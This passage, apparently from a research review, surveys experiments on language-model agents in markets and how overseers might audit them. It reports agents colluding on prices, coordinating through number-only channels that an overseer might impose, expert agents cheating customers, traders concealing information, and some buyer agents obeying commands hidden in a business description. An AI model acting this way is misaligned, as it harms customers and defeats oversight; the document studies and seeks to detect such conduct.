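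Agrawal and colleagues studied what a communication channel changes in a double auction with five sellers and five buyers, all controlled by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each unit was worth 80 to a seller and 100 to a buyer, so they took 90 as the competitive price. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could trade one unit. The sellers could see all current bids and asking prices, and in half of the 20 sessions they could also send one another a message each round.

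With messages, the sellers' asking prices stayed above 90 on average and grew more similar over time. Without messages, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. A separate language model that read the sellers' private reasoning also found more signs of coordination when messages were allowed.

In completed trades, however, the average price was 90.52 with messages and 87.71 without, with overlapping margins of error. The sellers' total profit was 451 with messages and 613 without, again with overlapping margins. Dividing each profit by the average profit per trade suggests roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Sellers who could exchange messages seem to have agreed on prices that many buyers would not pay. Messaging clearly made them try harder to collude, but this experiment does not show that it increased their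 profits.

Messages can also support coordination that people want. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, the units of text that language models read and write. Agents that worked separately found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. However, the researchers had confined the separate agents to each project's core code, and about half of the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, both methods found flaws at a similar rate, so most of the group's apparent advantage may have come from the freedom to search more widely. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, which suggests that they complement each other.

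### Restricting the channel to numbers

An overseer might allow agents to exchange data while blocking ordinary language. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues tested this restriction in *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), using pairs of GPT-4o agents in four two-player games, including Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma. Some pairs could write to each other in English, while others could exchange only lists of ten numbers with no agreed meaning. For comparison, some agents produced numbers without being told to communicate, some received random numbers from a computer, and some exchanged nothing. The researchers also told each agent to be either cooperative or selfish.

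The effect of English depended on the game and the agents' personalities. In a single prisoner's dilemma, it increased cooperation between two selfish agents but reduced it when only one was selfish. When these mixed pairs played ten rounds, English increased cooperation by the last round. In a single game of Chicken, the channel made no visible difference, while adding a selfish agent sharply reduced cooperation.

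Numbers were a poor substitute for English. In the single prisoner's dilemma they did not help the selfish pairs, and in the repeated games they usually led to about as little cooperation as random numbers did. Buscemi and colleagues also compared how cooperation rose and fell over ten rounds with the pattern under English, and found a correlation of 0.49 for ordinary decimal numbers and 0.44 for no messages. They conclude that blocking language may not be enough to prevent coordination, because the numbers agents chose were far from random. That caution is reasonable, but a difference of 0.05 is weak evidence that the numbers helped much. The agents also ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and a newer one might coordinate better through numbers.

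### When reports are corrupted

A channel can also carry false information. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of agents that repeatedly played a Stag Hunt. In the main version, five agents each chose whether to hunt a stag with the others or a hare alone. A hare was always worth 2. Hunting the stag was worth 4 if at least three agents chose it and nothing otherwise, so it made sense if the chance of success was at least 1/2. The agents chose in turn and could see the reported choices of those before them.

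The researchers reversed some agents' choices. If one of these agents chose the stag, the others saw "hare" with a made-up justification, and the game counted the choice as a hare. The agents did not know this could happen.

The group succeeded 97% of the time with one corrupted agent, but only 12% of the time with four. Most of this drop came directly from the computer reversing agents' choices, rather than from agents losing trust in one another. With four corrupted agents, the original choices would still have produced a success 78% of the time. But even if all five agents choose the stag, too few of those choices remain for the group to succeed once the computer reverses three or more.

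The agents did respond to false reports to some extent. Those whose own choices were never reversed chose the stag less often as corruption increased, and their decisions followed the public record. But the study has no matching groups of five without corruption, so we can't tell exactly how much the false reports changed behavior. The researchers also didn't test false reports while leaving the underlying actions unchanged, which would have separated the effect of misinformation from that of sabotage. Liu and colleagues recommend recording agents' original choices as well as the executed actions, because an overseer who saw only the executed actions might blame the agents for a fault in the system that carried them out.

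### How much depends on the instructions

In the double auction, a change in the instructions had about twice as large an effect on prices as the message channel did. Agrawal and colleagues added a note in which the sellers' chief executive said that the company tracked the average price of each seller's completed trades and would shut down a seller that failed to keep healthy margins. The average trade price rose from 90.52 to 96.26, and the margins of error for this comparison do not overlap.

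The note also changed the sellers' incentives. An agent judged by its average price benefits from refusing low-priced trades, even if its total profit falls. Total profit was lower on average with the note (378 compared with 451), although the margins overlap. The higher price therefore doesn't show that the sellers had become better at colluding.

Fish and her colleagues also found that seemingly harmless differences in wording affected how far prices rose. Hayler and colleagues relabeled the two states of Alice's light as red and blue. The payoffs stayed the same, but GPT models removed the wall more often. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) adds that the way a company deploys a model affects whether high prices last, so an auditor would need to examine the deployment as well as the prompt and the base model. A result from one set of instructions shows that coordination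 can happen, but it is weak evidence of how common coordination would be among companies that write their own instructions.

No agent in these experiments could gain or lose real money. This would be a serious problem in a study of people, who might behave differently if their own income depended on the result. It matters less for a language model, because a deployed pricing agent would also receive profit as a number in its input. A more important difference from deployment is that a company could intervene. It would presumably do so long before round 200 if its prices stayed fixed at a level that drove away most of its customers, as happened in some of the Gemini markets. It might also tell its agents to obey competition law, an instruction missing from the basic prompts in Lee's market and the double auction.

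Real buyers also have something at stake. In Lee's market, a fixed formula determined how much buyers purchased at each price, so they could not hold out for a better offer. In the double auction, by contrast, the buyers were language models themselves instructed to maximize profit, and the sellers who coordinated most on high prices had trouble finding buyers.

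## Experiments in which language-model agents hold different private information

Sellers often know things about their products that buyers can't check. George Akerlof showed in 1970 how this can shrink a market. Suppose half of the used machines for sale are good and half are bad. A good machine is worth 10 to a buyer and 8 to its owner, while a bad one is worth 4 to a buyer and 2 to its owner. Every machine is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold. But a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value of 7, and nobody will sell a good machine for that. Once only bad machines are left, buyers will pay at most 4. Good machines would stay on the market only if they made up at least two thirds of the total.

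Economists call it adverse selection when one party hides what it knows. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) contrasts this with moral hazard, in which one party hides what it does.

Private valuations can also block deals. Suppose a machine costs a seller 4, and only the buyer knows whether it is worth 10 or 6 to them, which are equally likely. Asking for 10 earns the seller 3 on average, while asking for 6 earns a certain 2. The seller therefore asks for 10, and half the time loses a deal that would have benefited both. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved more generally that when both sides have private valuations and neither can be sure a worthwhile deal exists, no voluntary bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

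### Experts who can cheat their customers

Some buyers can't judge a purchase even after using it. For example, a driver whose car runs again may never learn whether it needed the expensive repair. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated such markets with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

In each market, four experts compete for four customers. A customer's problem is big or small with equal probability, and only the experts can tell which. The cheap treatment costs an expert 2 and solves only small problems, while the expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer, and staying out of the market is worth 1.6. Each expert posts a price for each treatment before the customers choose.

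If no rules constrain the experts, a selfish expert gives every customer the cheap treatment and charges the higher of its two prices. A customer who expects this and pays 3 still gains 5 − 3 = 2 on average, so the market can survive, but half the problems go unsolved.

If customers can verify which treatment they received, the expert has to charge the matching price. Customers can then predict the expert's choice from the posted prices, because it will choose the treatment with the higher markup. Prices of 3 and 7 give a markup of 1 on both treatments, so the expert gains nothing by cheating. If it is honest in that case, the customer averages 5. Prices of 4 and 5 are lower on average, but the expert would earn 2 on the cheap treatment and lose 1 on the expensive one, so it would always choose the cheap one. The customer would then average 5 − 4 = 1, which is worse than staying out.

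The GPT-5.1 customers instead entered when prices were low and largely ignored markups. In one-off encounters, most markets broke down unless experts were liable for solving the problem or were instructed to value overall efficiency. Over 16 rounds, falling prices brought most customers into the market, but experts with default or selfish instructions kept cheating them. Making treatments verifiable worked no better than having no rules.

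The experts' instructions had a much larger effect. Experts told to value efficiency rarely cheated. Those told to dislike inequality almost never left a big problem unsolved, although they sold more expensive treatments to customers who didn't need them. But an expert's owner writes its instructions and profits from its cheating.

### Traders who each know part of the answer

Private information can benefit everyone if prices reveal it. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in a prediction market, where traders buy and sell a share that pays 1 if the answer to a question is "yes" and 0 if "no". Three agents traded in turn. The answer depended on three signals, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and together the agents always had enough information to work it out. An automated market maker set prices so that a trader who cared only about its current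 trade would do best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability of "yes".

In the easy version, each trader knows one of three signals, and the answer is "yes" if at least two are positive. Suppose all three are positive. The first trader sees its positive signal, calculates a 0.75 probability that at least one of the others is positive, and moves the price to 0.75. The second trader infers from this price that the first signal is positive. Its own signal is also positive, so it moves the price to 1.

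In the hardest version, each trader knows the other two traders' signals but not its own, and the answer is "yes" only if exactly two signals are positive. Again all three are positive, so the correct price is 0. The first trader sees two positive signals and doesn't know its own, so it moves the price to 0.5. The others can infer that the second and third signals are not both negative, because if they were, the first trader would have moved the price to 0. The second trader still can't work out its own signal and leaves the price at 0.5.

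The third trader can now solve the puzzle from the unchanged price. If the third signal were negative, the second trader would have known that the second signal was positive and moved the price to 1. The price stayed at 0.5, so the third signal must be positive too, and the answer is "no".

A theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky implies that fully rational traders would reach the correct price in all four versions. Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, and another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last two columns of the table give the share of markets whose final price was within 0.1 of the truth.

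| Version | Each trader knows | "Yes" requires | Signals in the experiment | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Its own signal | At least two positive | All positive | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | Its own signal | Three positive | Two positive | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | Its own signal | Three positive | All positive | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | The other two signals | Exactly two positive | All positive | 22.2% | 16.7% |

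The newer models did better in the first three versions but not in the last, although their mistakes there were less extreme. Among all the January teams, 30.3% of the very hard markets ended confidently wrong, compared with 10.4% in April. Two thirds of the April markets ended near 0.5, where the price gives no information about the answer.

Galanis concludes that the agents struggle when a task needs more than two levels of reasoning about what others know, which is close to the limit that experiments have found in people. The prices near 0.5 could also result from doubts about the other traders' reasoning. The third trader's inference is valid only if the second trader would have spotted its own opportunity, so a third trader that doubts this has good reason to stay near 0.5, much as the sellers in Rubinstein's email game had reason not to switch. An experiment could separate poor reasoning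 from such doubts by placing one model among scripted traders that always reason correctly and telling the model that they do.

Allowing the agents to post public comments had no detectable effect on accuracy, even though honest comments would have settled every market. The agents' private notes were about twice as long as their public comments. The agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three possible lengths of a market, even when they knew that the market would last nine rounds. The first two traders did not become more open at their last trade, when they had nothing to lose by being honest. Unlike the AI speculators that learned to collude, these agents made prices less informative without gaining from it as a group.

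### When one side has the better agent

A buyer's agent can reduce its disadvantage by asking questions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. A customer might want certain dishes at a restaurant with parking. The customer's agent didn't know which restaurants offered these or what they charged, and the restaurants' agents didn't know the customer's budget. An order that lacked anything the customer needed was worthless.

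The agents did well when they knew whom to ask. If the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers. With an ordinary search, the stronger models still did better than a simple rule that chose the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignored parking.

But the agents often stopped asking too early. Every model favored the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time and often choosing the third close to 0% of the time. A business could therefore gain more by replying quickly than by improving its offer. Customers also did worse when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three. Those represented by Claude Sonnet 4 lost 65% of their gains, and those represented by GPT-4o lost 4%.

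Some businesses made false claims, such as invented awards and reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models paid more to the businesses that lied, and often sent all their payments to a business that hid commands to the buyer's agent in its description. Customers never returned to the same business, so they could not punish it for lying. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the differences between them suggest that newer models may resist such claims better.

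In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price, and their agents then bargained without further human input. The company ran four copies of the market. Every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in two of them, while in the other two each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants exchanged goods only for the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets.

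For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Together, these estimates suggest that an item would sell for about $5 more if an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than if the roles were reversed, a large difference given an average price of about $20. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. One broken bicycle sold for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku, with the same buyer and seller.

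People with weaker agents mostly did not notice. Participants saw their results from all four markets without knowing which models had represented them. They rated deals by both models as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results.

This is weak evidence that people can't tell at all, because the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had preferred Opus. However, these participants could compare several outcomes for the same belongings. Someone who sold a bicycle through a single agent would see only one price and would probably find it even harder to notice a loss.

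Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on the price once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat at odds with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts affected how well their agents performed. In Anthropic's experiment, the better model's owner gained because the model used similar information more effectively.

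Galanis found a similar pattern in the prediction market. With the group's average fixed, each extra point on an index of model capability raised a trader's profit by about £14, while each extra point in the group's average lowered it by £11. By this estimate, a one-point improvement in a single rival costs a trader nearly £4. But only four of the twelve January teams mixed different models, and the traders within each of those teams always traded in the same order. Profit also depended on trading position. The third trader, who had seen both earlier trades, made about £20 on average, while the first two lost money.

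### When agents copy one another's answers

Sharing conclusions can destroy information, so it may not solve these problems even if hidden information causes them. Suppose 15 agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn. Each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, and sees the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them.

The first two agents each follow their own evidence. If they give the same answer, the third should agree with them even if its own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Its answer then reveals nothing about its evidence. The fourth agent and every later agent are in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade.

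The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their answers cancel out and the process starts again with the third agent. The group therefore settles on the wrong answer with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.49), or about 16%. If the 15 agents answered independently and then voted, the majority would be wrong only 5% of the time. In Morris and Shin's model, agents overweight a public estimate because they want to match one another, but a cascade can start even when every agent only wants to be right.

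Sharing evidence as well as answers could prevent a cascade among ideal reasoners, but it may not work for language models. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DarkForest* that agents may adopt one another's persuasive but mistaken reasoning, in which case their agreement no longer shows that several agents checked the answer.

In one system, each agent first answers without seeing the others' work. A program then groups matching answers and scores each group by its members' past accuracy and stated confidence, giving less weight to agents that tend to make the same mistakes as each other. A final model receives a short summary of these scores instead of the agents' full reasoning.

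For example, suppose one agent with a reliability of 0.8 gives one answer, and two agents with a reliability of 0.6 give another. The program multiplies reliability by 0.5 plus stated confidence. If the first agent's confidence is 0.9, its answer scores 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. If the others' confidence is 0.7, each adds 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72, and together they win with 1.44. But if the program halves their weight because they usually make the same mistakes, their total falls to 0.72 and the first agent wins. (The full formula also considers how reliable each combination of agents has been, which this example leaves out.)

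Across six sets of test questions, Li and colleagues report improvements of up to 30.7% over the strongest competing method. Their system needed as little as about 15% of the tokens used by methods with more communication. Both figures are best cases. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reducing communication, because the system can also use questions with known answers to learn which agents to trust.

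Li and colleagues also found that existing methods often lost a correct answer that at least one agent gave at the start. Some of this loss is unavoidable. If four agents guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, but there would be no way to tell which one.

### Verified disclosure and reputation records

In theory, adverse selection disappears when buyers can see quality. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies Akerlof's model to people choosing between AI systems of hidden quality, and under full disclosure the model's users choose according to true quality. But customers in Erlei and Meub's markets could see the prices and verify the treatments, and still failed to predict what the experts would do. Making experts liable worked better in one-off encounters, perhaps because it protected customers who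 didn't understand the experts' incentives.

Sellers could also disclose their agents' instructions. Erlei and Meub cite a 2025 study by Erlei in which people acting as experts could let a language model make their decisions. Experts who cared about their customers could win business from selfish experts if customers could see the model's objective. When the objective was hidden, customers trusted the models less than human experts.

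*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) builds on a model in which a capable agent can pretend to be less capable, but a less capable agent can't necessarily fake an ability it lacks. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence of inability than passing is of ability. The paper also finds that better evidence about agents gives an overseer more options, but that disclosing all of it is not always best.

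Giving agents more information can make them less open. In January, Galanis told a second group of trading agents the results of the first 1,772 markets, including that public comments had not affected accuracy. Prices did not become more accurate, and the agents' comments became less honest about their signals.

Reputation records had small and inconsistent effects in Erlei and Meub's markets. They often slightly reduced overcharging and the use of treatments too weak to solve the problem, but increased the use of unnecessarily expensive ones. The conditions were unfavorable to reputation because each customer could see only its own history with an expert. Everyone also knew when the last round would be, so a selfish expert had no reason to protect its reputation at the end.

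*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested eight conditions in a simulated market, including one with a public reputation score. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents bartered goods, and an agent could take its partner's goods without delivering its own. After each trade, an agent's new score was 0.9 times its old score, plus 0.1 if it had delivered. Every agent started at 1, so a newcomer that cheated three times in a row would still have a score of 0.73. The agents could also see how many trades each had made, which would help a careful trader spot newcomers.

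The best-performing condition was mediation, in which agents could let a neutral program carry out a trade for them. Unlike a reputation score, mediation doesn't depend on an agent knowing whether its partner is honest, because the program delivers both sides' goods. Ng and Shen also had language models try to disrupt the mediated market. The most effective attack reduced the honest agents' gains by 13.3%, but trade did not collapse. They did not run these attacks on the market with reputation scores.

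## What an auditor can detect from records of agents' behaviour

An overseer usually has to work from records, such as prices, bids, sales and submission times. A single-agent audit examines each agent's record separately. A joint audit examines how several agents' records depend on one another and can find coordination that no single record shows.

### Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark

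The simplest single-agent audit compares a seller's prices with those that one-shot competition would produce. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, a simulated regulator makes this comparison for language-model sellers and bases its penalties on expected damages. The penalties took the largest share of profits while prices stayed above the competitive benchmark, and shrank as prices fell back toward it.

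Researchers can calculate the benchmark in a simulation because they choose the costs and the demand formula. A real auditor probably can't, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) point out in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*. Suppose the price record shows our two sellers, A and B, both charging 10. That record is consistent with a cost of 4 per unit, in which case competition would have led to a price of 8. It is also consistent with a cost of 8.50 per unit, in which case the sellers would lose money at 8, so 10 is the only one of their two prices they can afford to charge.

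*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a test that uses only two sellers' prices. If the two price series fluctuate similarly, the test treats an average near the bottom of the price range as consistent with competition and a higher average as collusion. But the test assumes that both sellers use Q-learning, and the overseer must also know where the bottom of the range is.

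### Testing whether a seller could have earned more

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes checking whether a seller could have earned more by charging different prices. The extra amount it could have earned is called its regret. If sellers A and B both charge 10, A earns 30 a day but could have earned 40 by charging 8, so its regret is 10 a day. If both charge 8, A earns 20 and would have earned nothing at 10, so it has no regret.

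The audit deliberately does not count the future effects of a price cut, because it is meant to detect sellers that keep their prices high to avoid a price war. This applies even if A is right that a cut would start one.

Comparing A's earnings with those from the best single price is not enough. Suppose A can also charge 7. On half of all days, both sellers charge 10 and A earns 30. On the other days, B charges 8 and A charges 7, and A again earns 30. Always charging 8 would have earned A 40 on half the days and 20 on the rest, which also averages 30, and no other fixed price would have earned more. Yet whenever A charged 10, it would have earned 40 by charging 8.

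Hartline and colleagues therefore check, for each price a seller used, whether the seller would have gained by replacing it with another price every time. The resulting measure is called swap regret or calibrated regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) shows that the weaker comparison with a fixed price can fail badly. In its example, one seller manipulates another's learning algorithm so that both often charge more than the competitive price, yet both pass the weaker test.

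The audit allows sellers' prices to move together, since this can happen without collusion. Two hotels in a business district may both charge more on weekdays because they both know that demand is higher then. If every seller has almost no swap regret, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium, in which each seller responds as well as it can to what it knows. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) argues that regulators should accept this as competitive behavior, partly because any seller can achieve low swap regret whatever its rivals do.

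To calculate regret, the auditor needs to know what A would have sold at prices it didn't charge. A's software can provide evidence of this if it sometimes picks prices at random and logs each price, the probability of picking it and the resulting sales. If it charges 8 on a random 5% of days, sales on those days show roughly what A would have sold at 8 on the other days.

The original audit required every price to have some chance of being used. The refined version drops this requirement but assumes the worst case consistent with the record. Suppose A always charges 8 and sells five units. Its record doesn't rule out that it would also have sold five units at 10, earning 30 instead of 20. An honest seller could therefore fail the audit unless it sometimes charged 10 to show that nobody would buy at that price.

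The audit also needs a lot of data. By Hartline's formula, halving the regret the auditor tolerates quadruples the number of rounds needed, and so does halving the smallest probability with which the software tries a price. Hartline and colleagues consider the method best suited to online markets with frequent transactions.

A seller can also pass by appearing to have higher costs. If A's cost were 6 instead of 4, it would earn 20 whether it charged 10 alongside B or undercut at 8, so it would have no regret. An auditor who can't rule out a cost of 6 would have to accept the price of 10. In simulations, Hartline and colleagues found that colluding Q-learning sellers had high regret when the auditor knew the cost fairly precisely, but low regret when the range of plausible costs was wide. They suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, and note that a regulator could require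 pricing software to log the costs its users enter.

Some sellers, such as the Gemini sellers that stayed at 3.00 in Lee's market, would fail the audit because they price badly rather than because they collude. Hartline and colleagues accept such failures because good pricing algorithms are easy to obtain.

### What one agent's bids cannot show

Suppose two agents bid for an item, and the higher bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each bid is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the bids are independent, the probability that both are below x is x², so the expected winning bid is 2/3. If the bids are always identical, the winning bid is the shared bid, which averages 1/2.

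| Relation between the two bids | Average bid of each agent | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Always identical | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One is high whenever the other is low | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Identical bids cost the auctioneer a quarter of its revenue, but each agent's bids are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in all three cases. An overseer who compared either agent's bids with a competitive benchmark would therefore find nothing wrong. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, prove that when coordination changes only how agents' bids depend on each other, a test of one agent's bids flags coordination no more often than it flags honest bidding, however long the record.

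Regret audits also use the results of each bid, so they can catch the extreme case in the table. An agent whose bids always tie with its rival's could win every auction by bidding slightly more, which gives it high regret. But Xu and colleagues find that weaker coordination can escape this audit too, because honest agents also make bidding errors and so have some regret. In one simulated setting, honest bidders had an average regret of 0.0084, and coordination lowered it by up to 0.0068. An auditor lenient enough to pass the honest bidders would also pass the coordinated ones. This result comes from simulations rather than a general proof, and it assumes that unexplained variation in honest bids is error, not a sensible response to private information.

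Bidding alike doesn't always benefit the bidders. Suppose the item is worth 1 to both agents in the table and an outsider always bids 0.9. Together, the two agents earn an average of 0.0093 per auction when they bid independently but 0.0050 when they bid identically, because identical bids beat the outsider less often. In the simulations where outsiders' bids also varied unpredictably, coordination raised the group's profit in every case Xu and colleagues tried.

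### Screening for bids that depend on one another

Competition authorities already audit bids by human-run firms jointly, using tests called cartel screens. In 2003, Bajari and Ye proposed testing whether firms' bids remain correlated after accounting for known differences between firms and contracts. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) cites Imhof's finding that these tests missed too many colluding pairs in a known cartel in Ticino, Switzerland. The tests also need data on individual firms, which an authority may struggle to get before it opens an investigation.

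Bajari and Ye's approach also tests whether suspected cartel members bid as other firms would in their position. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) applies such a test to 14 firms that often bid together and finds that they behaved differently from the other firms. The analysis assumes that the suspects did not take turns to win.

The size of the groups an auditor examines also affects what the auditor can detect. *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021) screens firms in groups of three, because groups of three can reveal larger cartels, while groups of four would miss a three-member cartel. *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets* (2019) looks for close-knit groups of firms and finds that the suspicious ones tend to submit bids unusually close together. The paper stresses that this doesn't prove collusion.

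Screening many bidders also produces many false alarms. A market with 39 bidders has 741 possible pairs, so a screen that wrongly flags 5% of honest pairs would flag about 37 of them if nobody were colluding.

### Correlation from a shared base model

AI agents can make correlated bids without any plan to do so. Xu and colleagues tested 20 language models from 19 developers in simulated auctions. They ran each model under three different prompts, which made 60 agents. Each agent bid in 200 auctions at each of five temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). They then removed the part of each bid that was predictable from public information about the order, and measured the correlation between the remainders, called residuals.

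At a temperature of 0.3, the average residual correlation was 0.053 (95% confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078) between two deployments of the same model and 0.0001 between different models. These figures come from the strictest of three methods, which uses all six features of an order and allows for complex relationships between them. A simpler method that uses only two features gave 0.110 and 0.023. An auditor who leaves out public information that the agents use could therefore mistake their similar responses to it for coordination.

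A correlation of 0.053 is small. If two bids follow bell curves with the same average and spread, a correlation of this size reduces the gap between the average winning bid and the average bid by less than 3%. The estimate varies from 0.17 for one developer to −0.05 for another. Under the strictest method, the confidence interval excludes zero at only one of the five temperatures, 0.3. Many of the models are small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the figures may not apply to current agents.

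The paper is inconsistent about the effect of temperature. Its abstract says that the correlation falls steadily as temperature rises, with a p-value of 0.002, but its list of contributions calls the decline not statistically significant by the usual standard. According to the appendix, these statements rely on different tests. The first test uses every pair of deployments and looks for a decline within each developer's models, while the second uses only the five temperature averages and gives a p-value of 0.083.

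The first test uses much more of the data and is probably the better guide. However, under the strictest method the correlation doesn't fall at every step, rising from −0.008 at a temperature of 1.0 to −0.004 at 1.4. Xu and colleagues suggest a regulator could require higher temperatures to reduce the correlation. This would also make each agent's bids more erratic, and a company might reasonably object to paying for that.

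Similar models can be much more strongly correlated in other tasks than in bidding. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Spiro in which the forecasting errors of three independently developed models had correlations of 0.77 to 0.78. They suggest that forecasts are more alike than bids because competent forecasters approach the same right answer, and bidding has no such answer.

Sharing an algorithm can do harm without collusion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies two firms that each hire one person. Each firm can use its own ranking of the candidates or buy a more accurate one that is also available to its competitor. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

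Suppose there are three candidates, only one of whom is good. A firm's own ranking is correct half the time and otherwise lists the candidates in random order. The shared ranking is correct 65% of the time and otherwise random.

| Rankings used | Chance that firm A hires the good candidate | Chance that firm B does | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own | 45.8% | 45.8% | 91.7% |
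| Only A uses the shared one | 52.1% | 42.1% | 94.2% |
| Both use the shared one | 44.2% | 44.2% | 88.3% |

Each firm does better by using the shared ranking whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had kept their own. When the shared ranking misses a good candidate, the second firm relies on the same mistaken list, while an independent ranking would have given it another chance to notice them. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this loss can occur under fairly general conditions, even when no unusual event makes the algorithm fail.

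*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss from shared algorithms in a related hiring model and concludes that they don't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models. The hiring example shows that firms can make the same mistakes because they bought the same product, so correlated decisions give an auditor only weak evidence of an agreement.

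### When honest bidders look like colluders

Xu and colleagues analyzed 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain to see how a joint audit might perform in a real market. In these auctions, specialists called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have theirs added to the chain. The data contain 77,684 bids from 39 bidders. Public information left 44.5% of the variation between bidders unexplained.

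The bidders' residuals were strongly correlated, which makes coordination harder to detect. If honest bidders' residuals were independent, an auditor with 20,000 rounds of data could detect coordination that produced a correlation of only about 0.026, even after allowing for the number of pairs. After the researchers removed pairs that they knew belonged to the same operator, 5% of the remaining pairs still had correlations above 0.81. Removing pairs that submitted bids at nearly the same time lowered the 0.81 threshold to 0.50.

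To wrongly flag at most 5% of honest pairs, a screen would therefore need a correlation threshold of 0.50 to 0.81. More data didn't help. Among 55 pairs with long shared records, increasing the sample from 100 to 3,000 rounds reduced the level of correlation that chance alone would produce from 0.15 to 0.03, but the observed level fell only from 0.91 to 0.89. Xu and colleagues estimate that five colluding bidders could take 4.6% of the sellers' revenue at a correlation of 0.50, and 10.6% at about 0.91, the level before any pairs were removed.

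These thresholds depend on treating the remaining pairs as honest, which nobody has verified. If some of them were colluding or secretly had the same owner, a screen based on them would be too lenient. The timing filter could make the screen too strict, because it treats bidders who submit together as sharing infrastructure, and some of them may be real competitors. Block builders also don't run language models, so the Ethereum data are weak evidence of how correlated honest AI agents would be.

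The five most suspicious pairs of bidding identities had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other, but both identities in each pair belonged to the same operator, which is legal. Xu and colleagues know of no statistic that distinguishes this from a conspiracy. They propose that regulators count independent decision-makers instead.

The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares, measures concentration. Ten equal bidders would give an index of 0.1, and four would give 0.25. Over one day, based on how often each identity had the leading bid, the index for 40 identities was 0.0655, equivalent to about 15 equal bidders. Grouping the identities into 23 known operators and unidentified bidders raised it to 0.2277, equivalent to about four. Adding groups inferred from similar bidding raised it further, to 0.2782.

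With this approach, the overseer doesn't have to prove an agreement but still needs to know who operates each identity. The available labels covered only 24 of the 48 builders active that day, because a builder had to win an auction before it could be labeled. Grouping builders by similar bidding was an unreliable substitute for labels. At one threshold, it split one operator's five identities into separate groups and merged two different operators.

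It is even less clear how to count AI agents. Two companies that use the same base model may make partly independent decisions, and a residual correlation of 0.053 would hardly justify treating them as one bidder. A regulator could instead record which model each agent uses and measure how similarly the agents behave in that market. It would also have to consider whether copies of a model coordinate deliberately, which these measurements don't test.

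### Giving data to the overseer alone

Published data can help colluding sellers as well as the overseer, so it might collect data that rivals never see. Shops have to show their prices to buyers, but they could report their sales, costs, pricing probabilities and base models to the overseer confidentially. In an auction, the organizer could show the overseer losing bids without publishing them.

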